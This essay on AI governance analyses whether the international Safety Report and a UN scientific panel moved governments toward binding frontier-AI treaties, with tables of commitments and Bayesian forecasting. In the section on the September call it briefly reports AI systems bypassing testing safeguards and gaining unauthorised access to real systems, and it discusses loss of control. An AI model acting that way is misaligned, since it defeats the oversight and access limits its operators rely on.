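At the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the UN Panel published its brief on loss of control, Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and ways to verify their capabilities. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a "new global governance structure". He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

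Since then the United States has moved towards cooperation, but only with China. That week it agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries also expected to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is more substantial than exchanging incident alerts, because any limit on AI would require a way to test models, even if neither government has a limit in mind.

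The rivalry has not eased to match. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was warm in tone, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes they left unresolved. Washington has not softened towards the UN either. The US delegation spent part of November in Geneva resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. No American official appears to have withdrawn the objection to the UN Panel or said whether the United States will back the next Safety Report.

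The Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, could change some of this, but it cannot make a treaty. The president negotiates treaties and decides whether to send them to the Senate, where approval takes two-thirds of the votes. Any AI treaty would therefore need both Trump's cooperation and the votes of a good number of Republicans. Senators can also block a treaty more easily than they can bring one about, as their 95–0 vote before Kyoto illustrates.

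Congress has better tools for drawing attention to an assessment. Benedick credits it with organising many public hearings on ozone and commissioning several studies from the National Academy of Sciences. The new majority could do the same for AI, and the administration would find an American academy's report harder to dismiss as UN overreach. Such a report might still not change policy, as President Bush showed over Kyoto in 2001. Domestic law would probably matter more, though Trump could veto it. AI companies bound by US rules would, like the American CFC producers, have a reason to want their foreign rivals bound too.

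The new Congress could also make cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's changing politics and new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente with China. If legislators pushed for still tighter chip controls, the administration might lose the only channel on AI it has opened. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029 and the UN Panel members' terms end three weeks later, so the panel's first members will do almost all their work while this administration is in office.

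## Have AI commitments followed the assessments so far?

Governments made promises about AI before either assessment body existed and have made many more since. Judging whether the assessments influenced the later promises requires putting them in chronological order. The Safety Report first appeared as an interim version in May 2024, and the UN Panel published its first report in July 2026.

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Binding under international law? | Relation to the assessments |
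|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety promises to the Biden White House | Seven American AI companies | No | Came first |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No | Came first. Britain commissioned the Safety Report at the summit |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies | No | Four days after the interim Safety Report |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | No, but binding law inside the EU | Legislators settled the main terms in December 2023 |
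| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | European and other states | Yes, for states that ratify, once it is in force | Negotiators finished the text in March 2024 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | No | Less than two weeks after the first full Safety Report |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that choose to sign | No | Bengio led one of the drafting groups |
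| August 2025 | Resolution on the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | No | Created an assessment |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Mentions neither assessment |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No | No known link |
| October 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | The White House and some AI companies | No | No known link |
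| November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Mentions neither assessment |
| November 2026 | Decision to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons | Parties to the weapons convention | Undecided | The talks began in 2014 |

The table contains one treaty, and its negotiators finished the text before either body had published anything. The later commitments are all voluntary, though the autonomous weapons talks could still end in a protocol.

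### Rules that came first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and they agreed on the main terms five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Under the Act, the developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold only marks where closer supervision starts, so legislators did not need scientists to identify the point at which a model could cause a catastrophe.

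The Safety Report could still affect how the EU applies the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first Safety Report, was a vice-chair. Companies that sign the code must specifically examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first Safety Report covers versions of all four, but this overlap is weak evidence that the report persuaded any regulator, because some of the same people worked on both texts. Meta refused to sign the code but remains bound by the Act.

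The Act also gives the Commission a panel of independent scientists, who can alert it when they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. This panel is closer to the ozone panels than anything at the UN is, because it advises a body that already has legal powers.

The clearest link between an assessment and a law is in California. In September 2024, its governor vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked a group of academics for advice. The group published its findings in June 2025, drawing on the first Safety Report among many other sources. Legislators then based a new bill on the group's advice, and the governor signed it in September 2025. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. However, a US state cannot make treaties, and the academics influenced the law more directly than the Safety Report did.

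The treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, by coincidence the day Bengio's team published the interim Safety Report. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature.

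Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they need not apply the convention to national security. The convention does not limit what anyone may build. Negotiators could write it without an assessment because they were extending human rights law, which courts had already interpreted for decades, and an estimate of the danger from frontier models would have added little.

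The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen governments had signed and none had ratified. The Council's treaty office publishes a running count of ratifications, which matters more than the list of signatures.

Governments had an early chance to act on the Safety Report at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, because Bengio's team had published the first full edition in time for it. The countries that signed the summit statement praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but accepted no new limits. The United States declined to sign, as did Britain, which had commissioned the report. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

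### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly deliberately put the assessment first, so governments already had the UN Panel's report when they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Before the meeting, Kawamori interviewed the co-chairs of both bodies for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. One of them, Ressa, said that the world could not govern what it could not understand, and asked of the UN, "will its Member States move?"

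Speakers in Geneva used the Panel's evidence, often to argue about fairness rather than danger. The UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on safe and trustworthy AI, has several examples. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, a co-chair of the session, cited the Panel's figures on how much computing power the United States and China hold and its finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, play no meaningful part in the main international talks on AI governance. She concluded that countries with the most computing power also have the most say over which risks researchers measure and which tests count.

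One co-chair proposed that governments agree, before the 2027 Dialogue, on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, common ways to report incidents, and tests in more languages. Later they might recognise one another's audits. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, the other co-chair, wanted the Dialogue to link the UN Panel's work with other safety reports and with national AI safety institutes. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described his suggestions as guideposts, not recommendations, and said the aim was not to fit every country into a single model of governance.

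Even this limited aim is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the session that his team had tried and failed to use AI to match different sets of rules to one another. He said that transparency in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company must be able to produce logs and other evidence. The intention is similar, but a company that meets one requirement may not meet the other. Infosys would benefit from simpler rules, but Ahmed's example suggests that "common standards" may not follow quickly from a shared assessment.

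Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, recommended starting from the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the G7's 2023 voluntary code of conduct, both of which predate the two assessments. He said that Japan and Southeast Asian countries had compared their frameworks and found many more similarities than gaps.

The Dialogue ended without new commitments by governments. The General Assembly had not asked the first meeting for an agreement, so this doesn't mean that governments rejected the Panel's findings. They will not negotiate "common understandings" until 2027. Delegates have quoted the Panel, which is a necessary start for a body in its first year, but it is not yet clear whether they will make concessions.

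### Did the September brief prompt the September call?

Eleven weeks later, a group of leaders issued the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The call is the best available test of whether an AI assessment influenced governments, because it concerns the same danger that the UN Panel's brief had just described. The Dutch government published the call on 22 September, the day after the brief, so it is easy to read the call as a response to the brief.

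In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

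None of the signatories promises to do anything by a given date. The leaders use the word "mandatory" in their request to companies but do not say who would impose the tests. The Straits Times later reported that they had called for "binding" international oversight, which goes further than the text.

The leaders mention neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report. Their reasons for acting now are that AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

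The timing also makes it less likely that the brief prompted the call. Finland's president posted the call on 21 September, the same day as the brief and only about three hours after The News International reported on it in *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026). Twenty-two leaders could hardly have read the brief, agreed on a text and signed it in an afternoon.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had explained his motives beforehand in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (16 September 2026). He said that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms, and that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with other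 leaders about a political response and expected to discuss it at the UN the following week.

The official announcement fits his account. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish from the President of Finland, presents the call against a background of warnings in recent weeks by researchers, experts and the heads of the biggest American AI companies. It also mentions the UN Secretary-General, who had named uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks, alongside the climate and inequality crises. It does not mention the UN Panel.

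None of this rules out indirect influence. The Panel's July report had been public for almost twelve weeks, and its central warning about safeguards is close to what the leaders wrote. Some of the officials who drafted the call may also have seen the brief early. Bengio is a leading scientist, but he had given similar warnings for years before he joined the Panel, and the companies, not the Panel, made the Hugging Face breach public. The breach and the executives' warnings are enough to explain the call. Both texts appeared on the same day because they were meant to reach the same audience during the UN's annual week of speeches by world leaders.

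If so, the brief and the call had a common cause. For a forecaster, the brief was at most a sign of the concern that moved the leaders, and anyone following the news that September already knew about that concern.

Finland's page lists 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21, perhaps because another had joined, as the call remained open. She named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The signatories therefore asked for control over models that are mostly developed elsewhere, which is consistent with the prediction that states without frontier developers would be most in favor of limits.

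The Norwegian government seems to have known this. When a presenter on the broadcaster NRK asked the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change, he conceded that the question was fair (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). But he saw no alternative to using every diplomatic and political means, because a few companies in a few countries are at the research frontier.

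### The Security Council and Singapore's suggestion

Two days after the brief, the Panel's findings reached the Security Council, the one UN body that can bind every member state. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called a meeting on AI and international security. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it and urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global system for governing AI, 尚 and 谭 reported.

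Speaking as co-chair of the Panel, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Panel's mandate does not let it make such policy requests in its reports. The occasion was also awkward because the Panel is non-military and he was briefing the body responsible for international peace.

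Some of the companies' requests were close to his. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every state has already renounced those weapons, so such a ban would be easy to sign and would be poor evidence that governments are ready to limit AI development.

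Reports of the meeting mention speeches but no decision. The United States opposed new global structures, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it could veto any binding resolution on the subject.

In his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the September call, saying that governments must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) treats this as a proposal, but the minister's wording is more cautious. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI in his speech.

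Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money companies had at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested that a new institution might set technical standards, as existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He named three dangers: loss of control, rogue actors who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and wide political and economic disruption. Both assessments discuss all three, but most speeches and newspapers that month did too. Garekar does not report that Balakrishnan cited either assessment.

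A framework convention would be binding, which sets this suggestion apart from everything else governments said about frontier AI that week. Its obligations could be as light as those of the 1992 climate convention. But a speech does not start a negotiation, and for the climate convention the General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990. Governments had a text 17 months later. A similar resolution on AI would be a much stronger sign than Singapore's speech that a binding agreement is coming.

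### October to December

In the United States, by contrast, the White House and some of the leading AI companies had released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by mid-October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

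The Joint Commitment came after three versions of the Safety Report and two publications by the UN Panel, yet its form resembles the promises that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, before any assessment had been published. The Trump administration evidently thinks that frontier AI needs some safeguards, since it asked for these commitments, but nothing suggests that the assessments changed the type of policy it chose.

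The most detailed of the recent texts came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Nine companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. France, Japan and Britain signed after staying out of the September call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

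The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and accepted that their laws should determine who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. All signatories committed to sharing information about incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the summer's breach, both signed.

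These promises are more specific than the September call, particularly the one about shutting down models in internal use, which few outsiders can observe. But the signatories hedged several of them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth. This is fair as a description of the law, since companies signed alongside governments and nobody faces a penalty for breaking the text.

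The signatories in Paris listed the earlier efforts they were building on: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, the Security Council meeting and the September call. The list did not include an assessment. The Panel was connected to these efforts only through the Security Council meeting, where Bengio spoke as the Panel's co-chair.

Several governments want to continue in the same direction. Britain still plans to take AI standards to the G20 next year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

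EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* describes a November pact, first reported by the Financial Times, in which nine governments aim to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. The "safeguard" in the title is for the industry, not for people whom AI might harm. The accord does show that Washington will join other states on AI when the subject is competition.

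The United States and China continued their own dialogue, and the General Assembly's members split over the Russian draft on AI governance. Governments in these months had two recent international assessments to draw on and were more active on AI than at any time since 2023, but they were not working towards a shared binding text on frontier models.

Climate ministers at a comparable stage, in Geneva in 1996, quoted the IPCC when they called for binding targets. The leaders who signed the September call and the Paris Declaration wrote about loss of control, the subject of the UN Panel's newest work, without quoting the Panel. They may well have read its work, but quoting a finding in a declaration makes it a little harder for a minister to dispute that finding later, and these leaders have not yet accepted even that small constraint.

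## How far should a new assessment move a forecast?

The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 did not quote the UN Panel. A forecaster can still learn something from an assessment that ministers ignore, but how much depends on how likely the assessment was if a treaty is coming and how likely it was if one is not.

### The arithmetic of updating

Forecasters who revise a probability in the light of new evidence use Bayes' rule:

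posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% chance of a treaty means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose, for illustration, that experts would publish a worrying assessment 90% of the time when a treaty is on its way and 60% of the time when it isn't. Such an assessment would multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, raising them to 1.5 to 9.

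| Invented evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| One stronger sign | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two assessments, treated as independent | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2.25 to 9 | 20% |
| Two overlapping assessments, the later one adding 1.1 | 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 | 1.65 to 9 | 15% |

Multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 for the Safety Report and the UN Panel overstates the evidence, because Bengio has led both groups and the Panel cites the Safety Report. The ratio for the later report should account for the earlier one having already appeared, and may be little more than 1.

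From August 2025, anyone following the subject knew that the UN Panel would report to the Geneva Dialogue. An event that is nearly certain either way has a likelihood ratio near 1, however important it is, so only the content of the July report could be news. It was mildly surprising that 40 people, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on such a blunt text in four months. The General Assembly had set no date for the September brief, but the Hugging Face breach was public by then, and a forecaster who had already allowed for the breach should not count it again for the brief. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

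### Twenty-one problems

Nobody can observe the ratio for AI, but the record of other problems gives a rough idea. That record is easy to misread because researchers mostly study the treaties that exist. Dimitrov's *Science and international environmental policy* (2006) therefore compares two problems that produced treaties, ozone depletion and air pollution, with two that did not, forests and coral reefs. *International Nonregimes*, by Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, lists other subjects without a regulatory agreement, including tactical nuclear weapons and information privacy.

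The table below extends the comparison to 21 cross-border problems on which governments or international bodies have discussed rules since 1945. A major assessment is an expert review that governments or an international organisation sponsored and published before any treaty. A treaty counts if it obliges states to do something about the harm itself and governments adopted it within about ten years of that assessment or, where there was none, of their first formal discussions.

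| | Binding treaty within about ten years | No such treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Major assessment first | **7**: ozone, climate, long-range air pollution, mercury, persistent organic pollutants, nuclear fallout, biological weapons | **5**: forests, coral reefs, biodiversity targets, antimicrobial resistance, chemical weapons |
| No major assessment | **5**: long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles, blinding lasers, landmines, hazardous waste exports | **4**: tactical nuclear weapons, conventional weapons in space, information privacy, human cloning |

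An assessment preceded seven of the 12 treaties (58%) and five of the nine failures (56%). The ratio of these rates is 1.05, so a new assessment would raise a 10% forecast only to about 10.4%.

Some of the successes support the view that assessments help produce binding rules. From 1972 to 1977, a programme of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, measured how far sulphur travels through the air over Europe. It showed that most of the sulphur falling on Norway and Sweden came from abroad. Governments adopted a convention on long-range air pollution in 1979 and, in 1985, a protocol requiring a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, which Britain, a large exporter of the pollution, did not join.

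Persistent organic pollutants are long-lived chemicals, such as DDT, that build up in animals and people. In 1995 UNEP's governing council asked for a review of 12 of them, and governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001. A mercury treaty took longer. UNEP published its global mercury assessment in 2002, but the United States resisted a binding treaty until the Obama administration changed the American position in early 2009. An election, rather than a new finding, unblocked the talks, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013.

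Forests are the oldest case among the failures. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has assessed the world's forests since the 1940s. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments adopted a statement on forests that was "non-legally binding" by title, and 15 years later they agreed on another non-binding text. In a 2003 article, Dimitrov argued that this happened because scientists could measure how much forest was disappearing but could not reliably show how the loss affected other countries. If he is right, knowledge of a problem's cross-border consequences matters more for getting binding rules than knowledge of its extent. The September brief's finding that a failure in one company's AI can spread to other countries is the more useful kind of evidence, although it rests on one incident.

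Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, is harder for that theory to explain. Resistant bacteria cross borders, and researchers have estimated that they directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, a much firmer figure than anyone has for AI. The World Health Organization published a global report on resistance in 2014. Governments responded with political declarations at the UN in 2016 and 2024, but no treaty.

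More than 1,300 experts worked on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, published in 2005. Five years later, governments adopted 20 biodiversity targets through a conference decision under an existing convention, not as new treaty obligations. By 2020 they had fully met none of them at the global level. An international monitoring network published a worldwide status report on coral reefs in 1998, and no treaty followed.

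Plastics are missing from the table because the outcome is still undecided. UNEP published a global assessment in October 2021, and in March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Talks in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 ended without an agreed text, but the ten-year window runs until 2031.

### How fragile the ratio is

With so few cases, the classification of one or two problems changes the result.

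| Change to the table | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Mercury fails, because its treaty took eleven years | 0.91 |
| Plastics join as a failure | 0.97 |
| Plastics join as a success | 1.11 |
| Chemical weapons succeed, because a ban came in the end | 1.23 |
| Red Cross expert work on lasers and landmines counts as assessment | 1.35 |
| Plastics and chemical weapons succeed, and the Red Cross work counts | 1.57 |
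| Ten more problems join that nobody assessed or regulated | 2.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.5 to 2.2 if the 21 cases were a random sample, but they are far from random. Several were chosen because an assessment led to no binding rules or because a treaty was reached without an assessment, which pushes the ratio down.

The count of problems with neither an assessment nor a treaty is the one most likely to be too low. Such problems leave few records, so nobody can list them all, and adding ten would double the ratio. But many of the missing problems would be ones that no government took seriously. Ministers already take AI seriously, and a forecaster's prior should reflect that. AI is better compared with problems that had already reached the international agenda, and among those the ratio for an assessment as such is probably between 1 and 1.5. A new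 assessment would then raise a forecast of 10% to 14% at most.

### Assessments as a way to wait

The ratio is low partly because assessments are easy to commission. Governments that expect to negotiate want one, and so do governments that only want to appear active, so assessments are common in both groups.

Officials also use research to put decisions off. In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain. For much of that decade the Reagan administration answered Canadian requests for emission cuts by saying that scientists needed to learn more. Congress passed the cuts in 1990, before the programme published its final assessment. In 2024, ten years after the World Health Organization's report on antimicrobial resistance, governments issued a declaration asking for a new independent panel on the evidence. Rishi Sunak's speech before the Bletchley summit fits the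 same pattern, since he proposed a panel on AI and declined to rush into regulation.

When governments commission an assessment instead of negotiating, the assessment is more likely to appear in a world without a treaty, so the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the forecast of a treaty should fall. Forecasters usually cannot see motives, but they can see what governments asked the experts to do and how governments used the answer.

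### Features that should raise the ratio

Six features distinguish an assessment that is part of treaty-making from one that is not. Their order reflects a judgement, based on a few cases, of how much weight each deserves.

1. **A treaty draft refers to it.** In the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed to count emissions by methods that the IPCC had accepted. This sign comes late, because governments must already be negotiating, but it could easily deserve a ratio of 5, which would raise a 10% forecast to 36%. Only governments' drafts count. In a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that Washington and Beijing head a group of states that would limit the size of AI training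 runs. Neither government has taken it up.
2. **Negotiators asked for it.** In 1958 the nuclear powers sent experts to Geneva to study how to detect tests, and Eisenhower offered negotiations the day after they finished. UNEP's council asked for the 1995 review of organic pollutants so that it could decide whether to act, and it ordered treaty negotiations within two years.
3. **It covers verification.** The seismic experts who met in Geneva from 1976 designed what became the monitoring system of the comprehensive test ban. Verification matters most where a cheat would gain a lot, as with frontier AI.
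4. **The leading states took part.** American and European agencies sponsored the 1986 ozone assessment, and their officials then found it hard to dispute the science. Taking part doesn't guarantee agreement, as the American delay over mercury shows.
5. **It names a measurable threshold.** The ozone negotiators aimed for two parts per billion of chlorine. The 1994 protocol on sulphur in Europe used "critical loads", the amount of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without damage. The threshold experiments suggest that this feature should rank higher. But governments had signed treaties on both problems before they used either number, so a threshold has little record as an early sign.
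6. **Governments approved its text.** The IPCC's member governments have approved the summaries of six assessments, and only one of the six preceded binding national limits.

The table below scores the two AI assessments and, for comparison, three older expert reports. "Yes" earns one point and "partly" half a point.

| Feature | Geneva experts, 1958 | Ozone assessment, 1986 | IPCC second report, 1995 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
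|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft refers to it | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Negotiators asked for it | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Covers verification | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Leading states took part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Names a measurable threshold | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Governments approved the text | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total out of 6 | 5½ | 2 | 4 | ½ | 1 |

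Governments asked for the Safety Report at a summit, not in treaty talks. The UN Panel gets half a point because its reports inform the Dialogue, where governments are due to negotiate non-binding common understandings in 2027. Both get half a point for support from leading states, because China supported them and the United States did not.

Neither AI assessment scores well, but the older reports give reason not to trust the totals. The ozone assessment has the lowest score of the three, yet it preceded the most successful treaty. The Geneva experts' report has the highest, but governments took five more years to agree on a nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests. The Geneva score reflects how engaged governments were, but it doesn't measure how much each one stood to gain from a limit, which differed greatly between CFCs and nuclear tests.

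An assessment can also score high on these features without leading to a treaty. The 2019 global biodiversity assessment came from IPBES, whose member governments, including China and the United States, had asked for it and approved its summary line by line. Governments drew on it when they wrote new biodiversity targets in 2022, but those targets are not binding. The features are probably more useful for ruling assessments out, since one with hardly any of them deserves a ratio close to 1.

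### Published forecasts

Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions, has several questions on AI agreements. In *Will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established*, users estimate the chance that such a body will be created with at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies. The long-running *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers the two leading AI powers, and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is a nearly identical question about signing. The table gives the wording that determines how each question resolves and the date of each figure.

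| Question | Deadline | Date of figure | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will both the US and China join "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development"? | 2030 | October 2024 | 20% | Metaculus |
| Same question | 2030 | July 2025 | 19% | Metaculus |
| Same question | 2030 | October 2025 | 16% | Metaculus |
| Will a treaty of that kind "be signed by the US and China"? | 2030 | January 2025 | 35% | Metaculus |
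| Same question | 2030 | August 2025 | 26% | Metaculus |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" | Before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | Metaculus |
| "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed" | Before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% | Metaculus |
| "A new international organization focused on AI safety" with "participation from at least three G7 countries" | Before 2029 | October 2025 | 40% | Metaculus |
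| Same question | Before 2029 | 19 July 2026 | 35% | Metaculus |

The first full Safety Report came out in January 2025, between the first two figures in the table. The forecast for 2030 went from 20% to 19%, and the forecast for 2035 stayed at 30%. The signature forecast fell by nine points in the seven months after January 2025. Those months also included the start of the Trump administration and the Paris summit, which ended without American or British signatures, so the report may have had a small positive effect that other news outweighed. Only about 20 people had answered each of these two questions.

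The UN Panel's July report did not produce a visible jump either. The forecast for a new organisation stood at 35% eighteen days after publication, five points lower than nine months earlier. Part of the fall is expected as the deadline approaches, and the United States had voted against the Panel's members in the meantime. The main factors Metaculus displayed beside the question were American opposition to agreements and oversight, and the possibility that AI disasters would force countries to cooperate, rather than any scientific report.

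All the figures predate the September brief. Later figures could not show the brief's effect separately, because the brief, the leaders' call, the Security Council meeting and the Trump–Xi meeting in Washington all took place within four days. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a shared risk for the two countries but expected competition to get in the way. News of a US–Chinese dialogue should move a forecast about a US–Chinese treaty far more than a brief from a panel that one of the two governments rejects.

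Most of the gap between 5% and 35% comes from how the questions are worded. The organisation could satisfy the 35% question without limiting anyone, and the United States would not have to join. Canada, France, Japan and Britain all signed the Paris Declaration in November, so enough G7 members are at least working together. The organisation would not have to belong to the UN either. Linford (2026), in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, reports that OpenAI was promoting a US-led set of rules as a rival to the UN watchdog that the September signatories wanted. The 5% question is about a treaty that limits artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks), which would require the two rivals to accept a burdensome restriction.

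Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, had similar questions in March 2026, but with so few traders that one person's bet could set the price. In *AI Singularity (props)*, traders put 6% on a US–Chinese agreement to restrict frontier AI research before 2027. The two governments now have less than four weeks left to sign one. Traders in another Manifold market put 23% on an enforced moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034, which looks high beside the 5% on Metaculus, though Manifold's deadline is four years later.

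The June 2026 forecasts of 5% and 9% presumably already reflect the two AI assessments, because forecasters had by then seen two editions of the Safety Report and knew that the UN Panel was about to publish. Applying a ratio of 1.5 to either forecast for these assessments would therefore count them twice.

Forecasters could measure more directly how much a signpost should move a forecast by asking conditional questions before it appears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they put a treaty at 5% overall, but at 10% if the UN Panel's 2027 report sets out a way to verify limits on AI training. The odds would go from 1 in 19 to 1 in 9, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 for that feature. Such questions used to require a team of expensive forecasters. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting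 questions, but how well they handle conditional ones is still an open question.
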